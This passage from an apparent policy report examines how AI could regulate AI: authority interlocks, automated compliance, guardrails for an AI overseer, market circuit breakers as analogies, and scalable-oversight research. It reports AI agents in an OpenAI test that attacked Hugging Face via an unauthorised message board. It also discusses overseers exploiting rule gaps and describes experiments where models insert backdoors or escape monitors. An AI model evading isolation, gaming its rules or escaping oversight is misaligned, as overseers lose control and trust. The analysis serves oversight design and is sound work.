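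4. The system records each verdict. The responsible person can amend the documents in light of the record, or revoke the agent's authority altogether.

Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per order with approved suppliers. The interlock would allow a $3,000 order from an approved supplier immediately, deny the same order from a sanctioned supplier, and send a $6,000 order to a manager. The manager already made the relevant judgement when setting the limit, so the agent can place orders within it at machine speed without anyone watching.

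The architecture also includes a component that learns from experience but can only tighten the limits on its own. After a run of fraudulent invoices, it might reduce the spending limit to $2,000, but raising the limit to $8,000 would need the responsible person's approval. This asymmetry is sensible, although a limit that is too tight can also do harm, for instance by stopping a hospital's agent from ordering urgent supplies.

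The interlock does not apply to unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a copy of an open-weight model running on private hardware would come under control only when it tried to deal with registered parties, which could refuse it. Refusal is a real obstacle for an agent trying to open a bank account, but it would have been much less of one for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did not need their victim's agreement. Simulations comparing the architecture with existing controls were still running in November, so there is no evidence yet of how much harm it would prevent.

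### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the work companies must do to show that they obey the rules. AI could test other models for dangerous abilities, monitor security incidents, follow changes in the law, file reports and answer regulators' questions. The two writers generally disagree about regulating AI, but their argument is useful to both sides. If AI progress makes compliance cheaper, strict rules will do less damage to innovation and to small companies that cannot afford large legal departments.

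If legislators impose an expensive rule today because they expect AI to make compliance cheap, companies bear the full cost until the technology arrives. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

Their example is a law against exporting certain models' weights without authorisation. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing power and could substantially help someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen, either by raising the chance of success by 50% or by halving the cost. Testing for this now depends heavily on human experts, whom a large developer can afford and a small one may not. The law would take effect one month after the US Commerce Secretary determined that an automated test met these conditions:

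- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does.
- Every company subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 a model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

O'Keefe and Frazier's error rates are only illustrative, but they show why the human review matters. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. The test would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about ten harmless ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. Experts would then have to examine about 20 models instead of all 1,000.

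A trigger can also make a law start too late, because a dangerous ability may arrive before a cheap test for it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this and say the choice depends on whether policymakers worry more about acting too early or too late. Their own example fits the proposal poorly, because a pathogen can cause irreversible harm, and a government that has to prevent such harm should not wait for compliance to become affordable. It could instead apply the law immediately to the largest developers, which can pay people to do the testing, and use the trigger only for smaller ones.

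O'Keefe and Frazier also expect a trigger to speed up development of the test, since companies that build it would be sure of customers. But a developer that benefits from the delay could prolong it by buying the leading testing company and charging $11,000 a model. A more serious danger they mention is that somebody could use the automated test as a training signal to create the ability it detects.

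Once good tools exist, regulators could treat their proper use as evidence of compliance. A company that used an approved tool might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume it had obeyed the law unless someone proved otherwise. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this protection to companies that gave the tool false or incomplete information. They would also prefer several competing suppliers, so that no single supplier could raise prices and keep smaller firms from benefiting.

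Automated compliance would narrow the rule gap indirectly, by weakening a common objection to new rules. It could also help officials react faster. If the law required it, a company's monitoring system could report a breach like the one at Medicare within minutes of detecting it.

### How close to zero could compliance costs fall?

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, makes the stronger claim that AI will reduce compliance costs so far that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He goes through the EU's AI Act and concludes that AI can at least partly automate every compliance duty in it, including writing technical documentation, checking training data and producing training material for staff.

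Ohm's claim is less radical than it sounds, because by "compliance burden" he means paperwork and the skilled judgement that goes into it, not the cost of changing what a company or agency does. If a law bans facial recognition, for example, he does not count what the police spend on dismantling their systems and finding other ways to investigate. Suppose a rule costs a company $10 million a year, with $6 million spent on documentation and $4 million on making its product safer. If AI did the documentation for free, Ohm would be right, but the company would still pay $4 million a year.

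O'Keefe and Frazier list several costs that AI would not remove:

- Somebody has to guard a data centre in person.
- Some safety tests require people to probe a model themselves.
- A rule that makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights costs six months however good the developer's AI is.

Ohm agrees that some work will be hard to automate, such as review by a company's board or consultation with the public, because the law requires people to deal with one another. O'Keefe and Frazier expect this work to cost more than Ohm does. They also point out that a forecast of free compliance gives little guidance to a legislator who has to vote now, before other compliance costs fall.

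Ohm responds to doubts about AI's reliability by arguing that if it makes too many mistakes to handle routine compliance, governments have even more reason to regulate it. This is a fair point about regulation in general, but companies would still have to pay people to do the compliance work.

He also warns that if compliance becomes cheap, legislators could be tempted to write laws too complex for anyone to understand. Companies would use AI to handle the complexity, which could also conceal fraud. The rule gap would then shrink but the understanding gap would grow, because officials would be enforcing laws that neither they nor the companies could understand without AI.

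### AI that adjusts rules towards a goal

An automatability trigger changes only the date when a rule begins. Cuéllar and Huq consider rules whose content changes too, because the law itself contains a learning algorithm. They describe four forms:

- **Money laundering.** A statute specifies a learning tool that examines a bank's transactions. A bank that uses the tool is safe from liability, and the regulator directs the updates that teach it about new kinds of crime.
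- **Refugee resettlement.** An agency adopts a machine-learning model as its regulation for selecting people or families. The model takes account of changes in migration, the climate, international politics and regional economies.
- **Factory emissions.** The pollution standard is itself an algorithm, which resets its targets as manufacturers and their customers change their behaviour.
- **Vaccines.** Officials set a goal, such as reducing an epidemic as much as possible. The algorithm decides who gets doses and revises its decisions as data arrive on the disease and on how the public responds.

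The anti-money-laundering tool leaves people the most control, since the regulator decides when and how to update it. In the other cases, officials choose the purpose and the data, and the algorithm determines what that purpose requires at any given time.

To build such a rule, officials have to turn its purpose into a quantity that the algorithm can minimise. For factory emissions, it might be

harm from pollution + λ × cost of reducing it

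where λ (lambda) is the weight that the law gives to industry's costs. Suppose each tonne of pollution does $50 of harm. Factories can eliminate the first thousand tonnes for $30 each and the next thousand for $60 each. If λ is 1, the algorithm requires only the first reduction, because the second costs more than the harm it prevents. If a new filter later brings the second reduction down to $40 a tonne, the algorithm tightens the standard by itself, and nobody has to start a rulemaking.

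If λ is 0.5, the algorithm requires both reductions from the start, because it counts the $60 as $30. Data can't show which value of λ is right, because λ expresses how much a society is willing to pay for cleaner air. Cuéllar and Huq see an advantage in having legislators write a formula, because they then have to show voters the trade-offs that ordinary statutes often hide in vague words.

A regulator could use the same method to update a threshold for AI models. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ to cover equally capable models. A formula could lower it automatically, but the law would then cover more companies every year, which is the difficulty Hanson raised about controlling a fixed level of capability.

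These rules respond only to changes that their designers thought to measure. If factories switched to a pollutant that the sensors didn't detect, the emissions algorithm would record a success. Cuéllar and Huq warn that a rule can drift from its purpose because somebody specified the goal badly or companies manipulate the data. They suggest "tripwires" to prevent the worst excesses and periodic audits for bias. If the rule failed an audit, the law would lapse.

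They also see a democratic problem that has little to do with technical failure. An ordinary statute goes out of date, which forces later legislators to reconsider it, but a rule that keeps adapting could go on pursuing the aims of a majority that lost power decades ago.

Simple forms of automated regulation already exist outside AI. Some American toll roads automatically raise and lower their prices through the day to keep traffic moving. This works because traffic speed is easy to measure and a bad price does little lasting damage. With the most dangerous AI systems, the risks are hard to measure and a regulatory mistake could do serious, lasting damage.

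### Private regulators and their machines

A government that lacks the expertise to write detailed rules could have someone else write them. Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which companies and non-profits compete to regulate. The government decides the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every car manufacturer must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the required result.

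Private regulators would use AI in their oversight tools. A regulator might collect data from self-driving cars, use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely, and even modify their driving software. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, expects a competitive market to attract the investment needed to invent such tools, including AI that regulates AI. She thinks direct government regulation is unlikely to produce them.

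How much human judgement this replaces depends on the private regulator. One company might employ hundreds of inspectors, while another might let an AI system write and enforce its technical requirements with hardly anyone involved. A government that looked only at accident rates could not tell them apart. It might hand much of its oversight to AI without deciding to, unless it specified in the licence which decisions a person had to make.

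The nearest existing model that Hadfield discusses is FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities dealers and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve FINRA's rules. But FINRA has no competitors, so it provides little evidence about whether competition would produce better methods.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that such arrangements can fail. Credit-rating agencies, which also stood between the government and the companies they judged, had no formal oversight and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. US aviation officials relied on intermediaries to help oversee Boeing's 737 MAX, and their own supervision was badly underfunded. Private regulators may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Hadfield answers that a regulator caught doing this would lose its licence and therefore all its customers.

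That threat works well for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose one private regulator's methods leave a 1% chance of disaster each year and a better regulator's leave 0.1%. After ten years, the worse one would have a 90% chance of a spotless record, compared with 99% for the better one. So the government would have to judge their methods instead of their results, which requires the expertise it was trying to avoid needing.

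The market for frontier models may also be too small to support competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that such competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. Their proposal therefore seems better suited to the many businesses that use AI in hiring, lending or transport than to the few that build the most powerful models. When they wrote the proposal, Clark was a founder of Anthropic and Hadfield was advising OpenAI, as both disclosed.

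Two Californian bills, as drafted in 2025, include parts of the idea. Senate Bill 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models as safe. A developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury the model caused. As in a regulatory market, the state would approve private regulators, but developers could choose not to use them, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy the service. Assembly Bill 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help customers find an auditor, but the bill would not set an outcome for the auditor to achieve.

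Neither draft would require anyone to hand a decision to AI. Hadfield says regulatory markets go beyond the methods governments use now, so their supporters cannot yet cite results.

### AI that designs the rules

O'Keefe and Frazier think automated compliance would work best if regulators automated their own work too. AI could draft many more versions of a rule than a regulator's staff could. Companies' AI systems, which would have detailed information about their businesses, could report how each version would affect them. The regulator's AI would then analyse these reports, and officials would choose a version.

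The company's and the regulator's AI systems could also communicate after the rule took effect. A company's system might query the regulator's about whether a planned product was legal and receive an answer almost immediately. To protect trade secrets, the regulator's system could withhold the company's information from human officials unless a dispute arose. Companies that now wait months for guidance would find this much more convenient, but the regulator would issue a large amount of advice that none of its staff had read.

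In this arrangement people still make the rule, and O'Keefe and Frazier say that many tasks of government should remain exclusively human. But if the AI drafts 500 versions and shows officials the five it rates best, it has rejected 495 on their behalf and could have more influence over the rule than the people who sign it. Officials could limit that influence by setting the criteria for the shortlist and reading a random sample of the rejected drafts.

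In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described what it would mean to hand all oversight to AI. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would have access to surveillance systems and robots around the world. It would prevent dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, while people worked out how to develop them safely. It would also help end disease and scarcity. Goertzel would give it a strong aversion to changing its own goals and to doing anything that most of humanity would oppose. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

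People would set the Nanny's aim at the start, and it would then decide for itself which technologies to stop and how. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since no government could overrule it. It could write and enforce rules as fast as technology changed, so the rule gap and the reaction gap might disappear. The understanding gap would probably grow, because people would depend on a regulator whose reasons they could not fully follow.

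Goertzel proposed the Nanny as a possibility worth studying, but its builders would need to create an AI more capable than themselves and align it correctly before they had the extra time it was supposed to give them. If they got its goals wrong, its resistance to changing them would preserve the mistake, perhaps for the full 200 years.

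## How would human-set guardrails bind an AI regulator?

Goertzel would fix the AI Nanny's limits once and leave them in force for up to 200 years. Most proposals for AI oversight assume that people will set the limits, watch how the system behaves within them and change them when they turn out to be wrong. This requires specific limits, because an order to "keep AI safe" doesn't settle which systems an AI overseer may inspect, what it may do to them or when it must leave a decision to somebody else.

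A complete set of guardrails covers eight things:

- The mandate names the systems and dangers the overseer is responsible for, so that a tool built to detect cyberattacks doesn't start policing chatbots' opinions.
- Some actions are forbidden even if the overseer calculates that they would do good. It might never be allowed to delete a company's data, for example, or to alter its own instructions.
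- Measurable thresholds determine when it acts, in terms that another person or program could check.
- It must record its evidence and reasons, in a log that it cannot edit.
- Certain decisions need human approval, and the guardrail has to state what happens if nobody answers in time.
- Companies can appeal to someone with the power to overturn a decision.
- The overseer's authority expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.
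- There is a safe way to stop, so that people can switch the overseer off without leaving dangerous systems unwatched.

These parts can conflict because human approval slows down decisions that the overseer exists to make quickly. If the overseer may act when no one replies, no human checks its decisions overnight, but if it must wait for a reply, an attacker can wait until the office is closed.

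### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long experience of controlling regulators who know more than they do. When Congress creates an agency to handle a technical subject, the agency soon has better information than Congress or the courts. It may also drift from its purpose because of industry capture or internal pressures. Caputo argues that an AI system with a role in governance would present the same two problems, and that administrative law, the body of rules that controls agencies, offers ways to manage both.

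One of his lessons is to delegate only for specific and limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 Supreme Court case about a law that let the president adjust import duties. The law's aim was to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and it barred him from raising or lowering a duty by more than half. An AI that adjusted rules towards a goal would likewise need both an aim and a limit.

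Some decisions may be too important to delegate, or at least to delegate by implication. US courts require Congress to be extremely explicit when it hands an agency a "major question". Caputo suggests that people, or AI systems under close human instruction, should design critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous military AI. He also notes that in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them. By the same logic, an AI overseer should not have the final say on the scope of its own mandate.

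Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge may be unable to tell whether an agency's chemistry is right, but can check that it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented later. Caputo wants AI systems to give reasons too. He thinks researchers who inspect a model's internal workings, or monitor its written reasoning, might eventually learn more about why it acted than a court can learn about an agency. This is only a hope for now, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision, and its explanation may not match the process that led to it.

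Agencies must also consider the public's comments on their draft rules. In a 1977 case that Caputo cites, an appeals court refused to enforce a food-safety rule against producers of smoked whitefish, partly because officials had not answered the producers' objection that the required heating would ruin the fish. Caputo would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider public comments and respond to them. That is practical when people are writing an overseer's guardrails, but an overseer with minutes to stop an attack has no time for it.

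Caputo doesn't think relying on a more expert body is a failure in itself. Congress would have to rebuild itself completely to do its agencies' work, and that would make it a worse legislature.

Caputo applies these lessons to the thresholds at which a company must comprehensively evaluate an AI system's risks. Setting a threshold requires knowing what the system can do, what is happening in the outside world and how dangers arise in fields from biology to cybersecurity. He would let an AI do much of the research and propose a threshold, provided it had clear guidance and followed a set process. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

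Suppose the guidance is to catch at least 99% of dangerous models while evaluating no more than 20 models a year. The AI concludes that any model scoring above 60 on a certain test should get a comprehensive evaluation. People made the value judgement when they chose those two limits, and the AI turned it into a threshold on a test. If no threshold satisfies both limits, one has to be relaxed, and people should decide which. The guidance therefore has to require the AI to report the conflict instead of, for example, lowering the 99% target to 95% without telling anyone.

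### What agencies have that AI lacks

Agencies consist of people, and a legislative committee can question those people under oath, their superiors can dismiss them, and prosecutors can charge them with crimes. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI governance badly. The fit is probably worst for an AI regulator, because much of the law's force comes from what can happen to officials who ignore it.

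*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that human staff are an important check on government. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law and good reason to fear punishment, so some will resist an abusive order. An AI system wouldn't fear prosecution or worry about its reputation, and unless the law required otherwise, its builders could make it completely obedient. One AI system might also eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, so a single flaw could affect every decision and do far more damage than one bad official can.

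People can switch off an AI regulator, much as they can dismiss a human official. But if the AI has replaced the staff who used to do the job, there may be nobody left who can do it, and another AI from the same developer may have the same faults.

AI also has some advantages over human subordinates. A regulator can test it on a thousand small variations of the same case before giving it any authority, though the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Caputo adds that people can often correct a faulty algorithm in ways that might be impossible with a biased person.

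LawAI proposes a law that would bar the US government from using AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless Congress first approved the specific system. The president would have to describe the system to Congress, which would then vote on an ordinary bill to approve it. The bill could name the permitted users, require regular reports, set an expiry date and cancel the approval if the government broke any of the conditions.

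Requiring Congress to approve changes to an AI regulator would provide strong democratic control, but it would be slow. Congress could approve some changes in advance, such as security fixes and better user interfaces. But adapting the regulator to a new kind of danger, the change most likely to be urgent, might well need another act of Congress.

### The flash crash and circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have used automatic limits to control fast trading for decades. In October 1988, US exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a steep fall. According to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012), it had been triggered once, in 1997, and failed to go off during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

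The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated that crash together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it to a large automated sale in an already nervous market. At 2:32 pm, a large investor started a programme to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The programme set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the programme sold faster.

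At about 2:45:28 pm the futures price fell 12.75 points in roughly half a second. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The pause was long enough for buyers to return, though too short for anyone to investigate the cause.

Individual shares had no such safeguard. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that the damage affected many individual securities but wasn't broad enough to trigger the market-wide breaker, which then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

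Regulators' first response took effect on 11 June, 36 days after the crash. If the price of any S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it halted for five minutes, according to The Trade's *SEC approves circuit breakers for immediate start*. But these circuit breakers reacted only after a trade, so a single mistaken trade could trigger one. In May 2012 the SEC approved a better design, which prevents trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The exchanges began using these bands on 8 April 2013, about 35 months after the crash.

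The temporary breakers were also due to expire on 31 July 2012, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. Without an extension, that would have left a gap of more than eight months. An expiry date makes people reconsider a rule, but it can also remove protection before the replacement is ready.

The market-wide breaker changed too. Since 2013, trading has halted for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 when it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% limit halted trading on four days, including 16 March, when the market crossed it one second after opening.

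*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, but an academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, broadly agrees. It finds that volatility rose right after each reopening but that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. Other countries use similar rules. South Korea's exchange halted trading for 20 minutes on 15 October 2026, according to *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026).

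Even these simple limits can go wrong. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that an SEC study partly blamed trading rules and opening procedures for the volatility. Each price band is set around a reference price, and the exchanges' method often produced a skewed one when a product had not traded in the opening auction. The bands then halted trading even when prices were reasonable. The exchanges changed the method in July 2016, almost 11 months later.

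### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had a limit that could have stopped its losses on 1 August 2012, but had not connected it to anything. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated the old program. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that the old program used to detect completed orders, and had never retested the program.

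When the market opened at 9:30 am, the old program began filling customers' orders over and over. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with some $6.65 billion of shares that it had bought or sold by mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were accumulating, but exceeding it did not stop further orders. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately.

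Knight's staff had a chance to catch the error before trading began. From 8:01 am, the firm's system sent them 97 emails naming the old program, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The old program then started on those servers too.

A written rule had not been enough either. Since 2011 the SEC had required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, and Knight had concluded from its own review that it complied. After an earlier error, in October 2011, cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, the firm fixed only that fault and never checked whether its controls could stop erroneous orders in general. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

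### Why a market halt is easier than an AI halt

A market circuit breaker works because it depends on price, a number that everyone can see. It trips whatever the cause of the fall, so the same rule can deal with a runaway sales programme and a pandemic. No single number measures how dangerous an AI model is, so regulators have to use substitutes, such as test scores or incident counts, and these can stop tracking the danger without anyone noticing.

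A mistaken market halt also does little harm. Investors wait 15 minutes and still own their shares, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades. Suspending an AI model could interrupt a hospital's work, while failing to suspend it could let attackers steal data that nobody can recover. Because either mistake could do serious harm, a threshold that errs in the safe direction is much harder to choose.

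The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading on every US stock exchange at once, so sellers can't move to another one. But users of a suspended AI model could switch to a rival's model, or to an open-weight model running on their own computers.

Exchanges also get regular practice. They test the market-wide circuit breaker four times a year, and real crises are common enough to reveal faults. An AI overseer might go years without facing the kind of emergency it was built for, and the next one might look quite different from the last.

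Some limits on AI meet these conditions. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated from one another, so a program could have treated any message between them as a breach. Pausing the test would have done little harm, and an automatic stop after the first message might have prevented the attack. But the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, so the program would have had to monitor a channel OpenAI didn't expect them to use.

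### An overseer that can suspend a model

Suppose a country authorises an AI overseer to suspend public access to a frontier model that people are using for cyberattacks. Its legislature writes these guardrails:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Stop serious cyberattacks carried out with frontier models that developers run for customers on their own servers |
| Forbidden actions | Changing its own rules, deleting a model, suspending a model for the opinions it expresses, or cutting off hospitals and emergency services |
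| Threshold | In any 24 hours, the model breaks into the computers of at least three organisations that had not registered a security test |
| Reasons and records | Within one minute, the overseer sends its evidence to the regulator and the developer and stores a copy it cannot edit |
| Human approval | A suspension ends after 12 hours unless a named official extends it, and the official can lift it sooner |
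| Appeal | A panel of judges and engineers decides within 48 hours |
| Expiry | The overseer's authority lapses after a year unless the legislature renews it |
| Safe stop | Two officials acting together can switch the overseer off, after which human duty officers take over its monitoring and any current suspensions |

These rules would handle an ordinary attack well. If criminals used the model to break into a third company at 2:10 a.m., the overseer could suspend the model within seconds. An official would review the evidence later that morning and extend the suspension while the developer repaired its safeguards. A mistaken suspension would last at most 12 hours unless an official wrongly extended it.

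Suppose researchers discover a serious flaw in software that hundreds of thousands of organisations use. Criminals start exploiting it with an open-weight model on their own computers, which is outside the overseer's mandate. Companies rush to check whether they are vulnerable by asking the frontier model to try to break into their systems. Most don't register these security tests, because registration takes a day. Within minutes the model has broken into hundreds of the organisations that asked it to try.

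The overseer suspends the model. The overseer has obeyed every rule, and its log correctly shows that the model crossed the threshold. But the defenders have lost their best tool to attackers who still have their own. An official can lift the suspension once she understands what has happened. If this takes four hours, the human check has prevented eight more hours of harm, but the defenders have still faced the attackers for four hours without the model.

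The legislature had treated unregistered break-ins as a sign of attacks, but in this emergency not all of them were attacks. It could amend the threshold to exempt companies that test their own systems. Criminals would then claim to own the systems they were attacking, so the overseer would need a fast way to verify ownership, and the legislature would have to write rules for that too.

### Who keeps the guardrails up to date?

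Each of these amendments has to go through the regulatory cycle. Although the overseer applies the rules at machine speed, people still have to write them, so updates to the rules still lag behind changes in AI.

The size of the problem depends on how long a guardrail stays sound and how long people take to replace it. If people start work on a replacement as soon as a guardrail fails, then

share of time with a sound guardrail = *L* ÷ (*L* + *R*)

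where *L* is how long each version stays sound and *R* is how long a revision takes. If a threshold lasts two years and a revision takes six months, the overseer has a sound threshold 80% of the time. If faster AI progress reduces *L* to three months, the share falls to a third. For the rest of the time, the overseer quickly and consistently enforces a rule that no longer fits, as the exchanges' computers did 1,278 times in one day.

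The stock exchanges needed 36 days for their quick fix and about 35 months for a durable one, although share trading changed little in that time. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow by about a quarter in 36 days and more than 400-fold in 35 months. Emergency amendments could therefore keep up for a while, but carefully considered ones probably could not.

A legislature could avoid constant revision by writing a much broader rule, such as "suspend a model whenever this would reduce serious harm". Under that rule, a capable AI overseer might have realised that the companies were testing themselves and left the model running. But the overseer would also have to decide what counts as serious harm, and whether protecting a thousand companies from theft justifies taking away a tool that doctors use. A rule broad enough never to need revision leaves the AI to make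 the value judgements that people meant to keep for themselves.

Congress has given human agencies equally vague instructions, such as telling the Federal Communications Commission to license broadcasters according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Officials can interpret such words fairly well because they live in the society they regulate, and legislators can call them in to explain an odd interpretation. An AI overseer might interpret the same words in a way that no official would consider.

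Detailed rules don't remove this risk, because they always leave gaps. LawAI warns that clever AI systems will be good at finding these gaps, and that exploiting them would be legal by definition. A rule against deleting a model, for example, doesn't stop an overseer from suspending it again every 12 hours.

The weakness affects some of the eight parts more than others. Rules about reasons, appeals and public comment last a long time, and a US statute on agency procedure from 1946 is still in force. Thresholds go out of date much sooner. The original market-wide circuit breaker was set at a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index, which became a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. Exchanges had raised the trigger by 1997, but it still halted trading that year after a fall of only about 4.5%.

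A legislature could therefore put the procedures and forbidden actions in a statute and let a small expert body change the thresholds within days, inside a range that the statute sets. This would greatly shorten *R* for the parts that go out of date fastest. It would not help with a danger that requires a threshold outside that range, or with one that the thresholds don't measure.

The overseer could also have orders to refer any unfamiliar case to a person. This sensible precaution works only if the overseer can tell that a case is unfamiliar. The companies' tests of their own systems would have looked like the attacks it was built to stop, so it would have had no reason to refer them.

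## Can an AI overseer check a more capable AI?

An overseer is less able to recognise unfamiliar cases when the system it watches is more capable than it is. It may miss important problems, as a trainee auditor may miss a fraud that an expert designed. The regulator could instead use an AI as capable as the frontier model, but then every doubt about the frontier model's alignment applies to the overseer too. Adding a second overseer to check the first would leave the same doubts about the second.

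Developers face the same regress when they use AI to make AI safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which people first confirm that one generation of AI agents is trustworthy. Those agents then help gather the evidence that the next generation is safe, and so on up to superintelligence. The plan works only if the first generation really is trustworthy and each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. If an unsafe generation passes by mistake, it helps judge all the later ones.

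### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the attempt to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems scalable oversight. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI. There are several methods:

- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.
- Iterated amplification splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers.
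- Weak-to-strong training teaches a strong model from a weaker model's answers, in the hope that it learns the task without copying the mistakes.

Debate has done better in experiments than "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. A regulator that lets a developer's AI explain why the developer's new model is safe is relying on a consultant. The regulator would probably do better if another system argued the opposite.

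Theorists have also proved guarantees for some forms of debate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions work on when debate stays reliable even if one side's argument is too tangled for anyone to find its flaw. But a proof covers only debates that meet its assumptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production.

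### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker overseer's chances change with the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from defeating oversight:

- **Mafia.** Villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** A judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right.
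- **Backdoor Code.** One model inserts a hidden fault into a working program, and another inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

They then gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, with separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

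chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is about 9%. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They then fitted lines relating this general rating to skill in each game.

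The lines differed a good deal. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, though mainly because stronger models more often produced working backdoors, which were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

When the AI being overseen (the Houdini) had a general rating 400 points above its overseer's (the Guard's), the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would score by picking sides at random. The chances generally fell further as the gap widened.

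These estimates already assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Suppose the target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, each general point adds one point of skill in the game, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage against an equal opponent. A single check succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed is more than triple that of a single check, but still only 33%. With eight steps it falls to 27%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

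The danger also accumulates if every new generation of models needs a fresh check. If one check fails with probability *p* and checks happen at intervals of *τ*, the time until the chance of having avoided any failure drops to a half is

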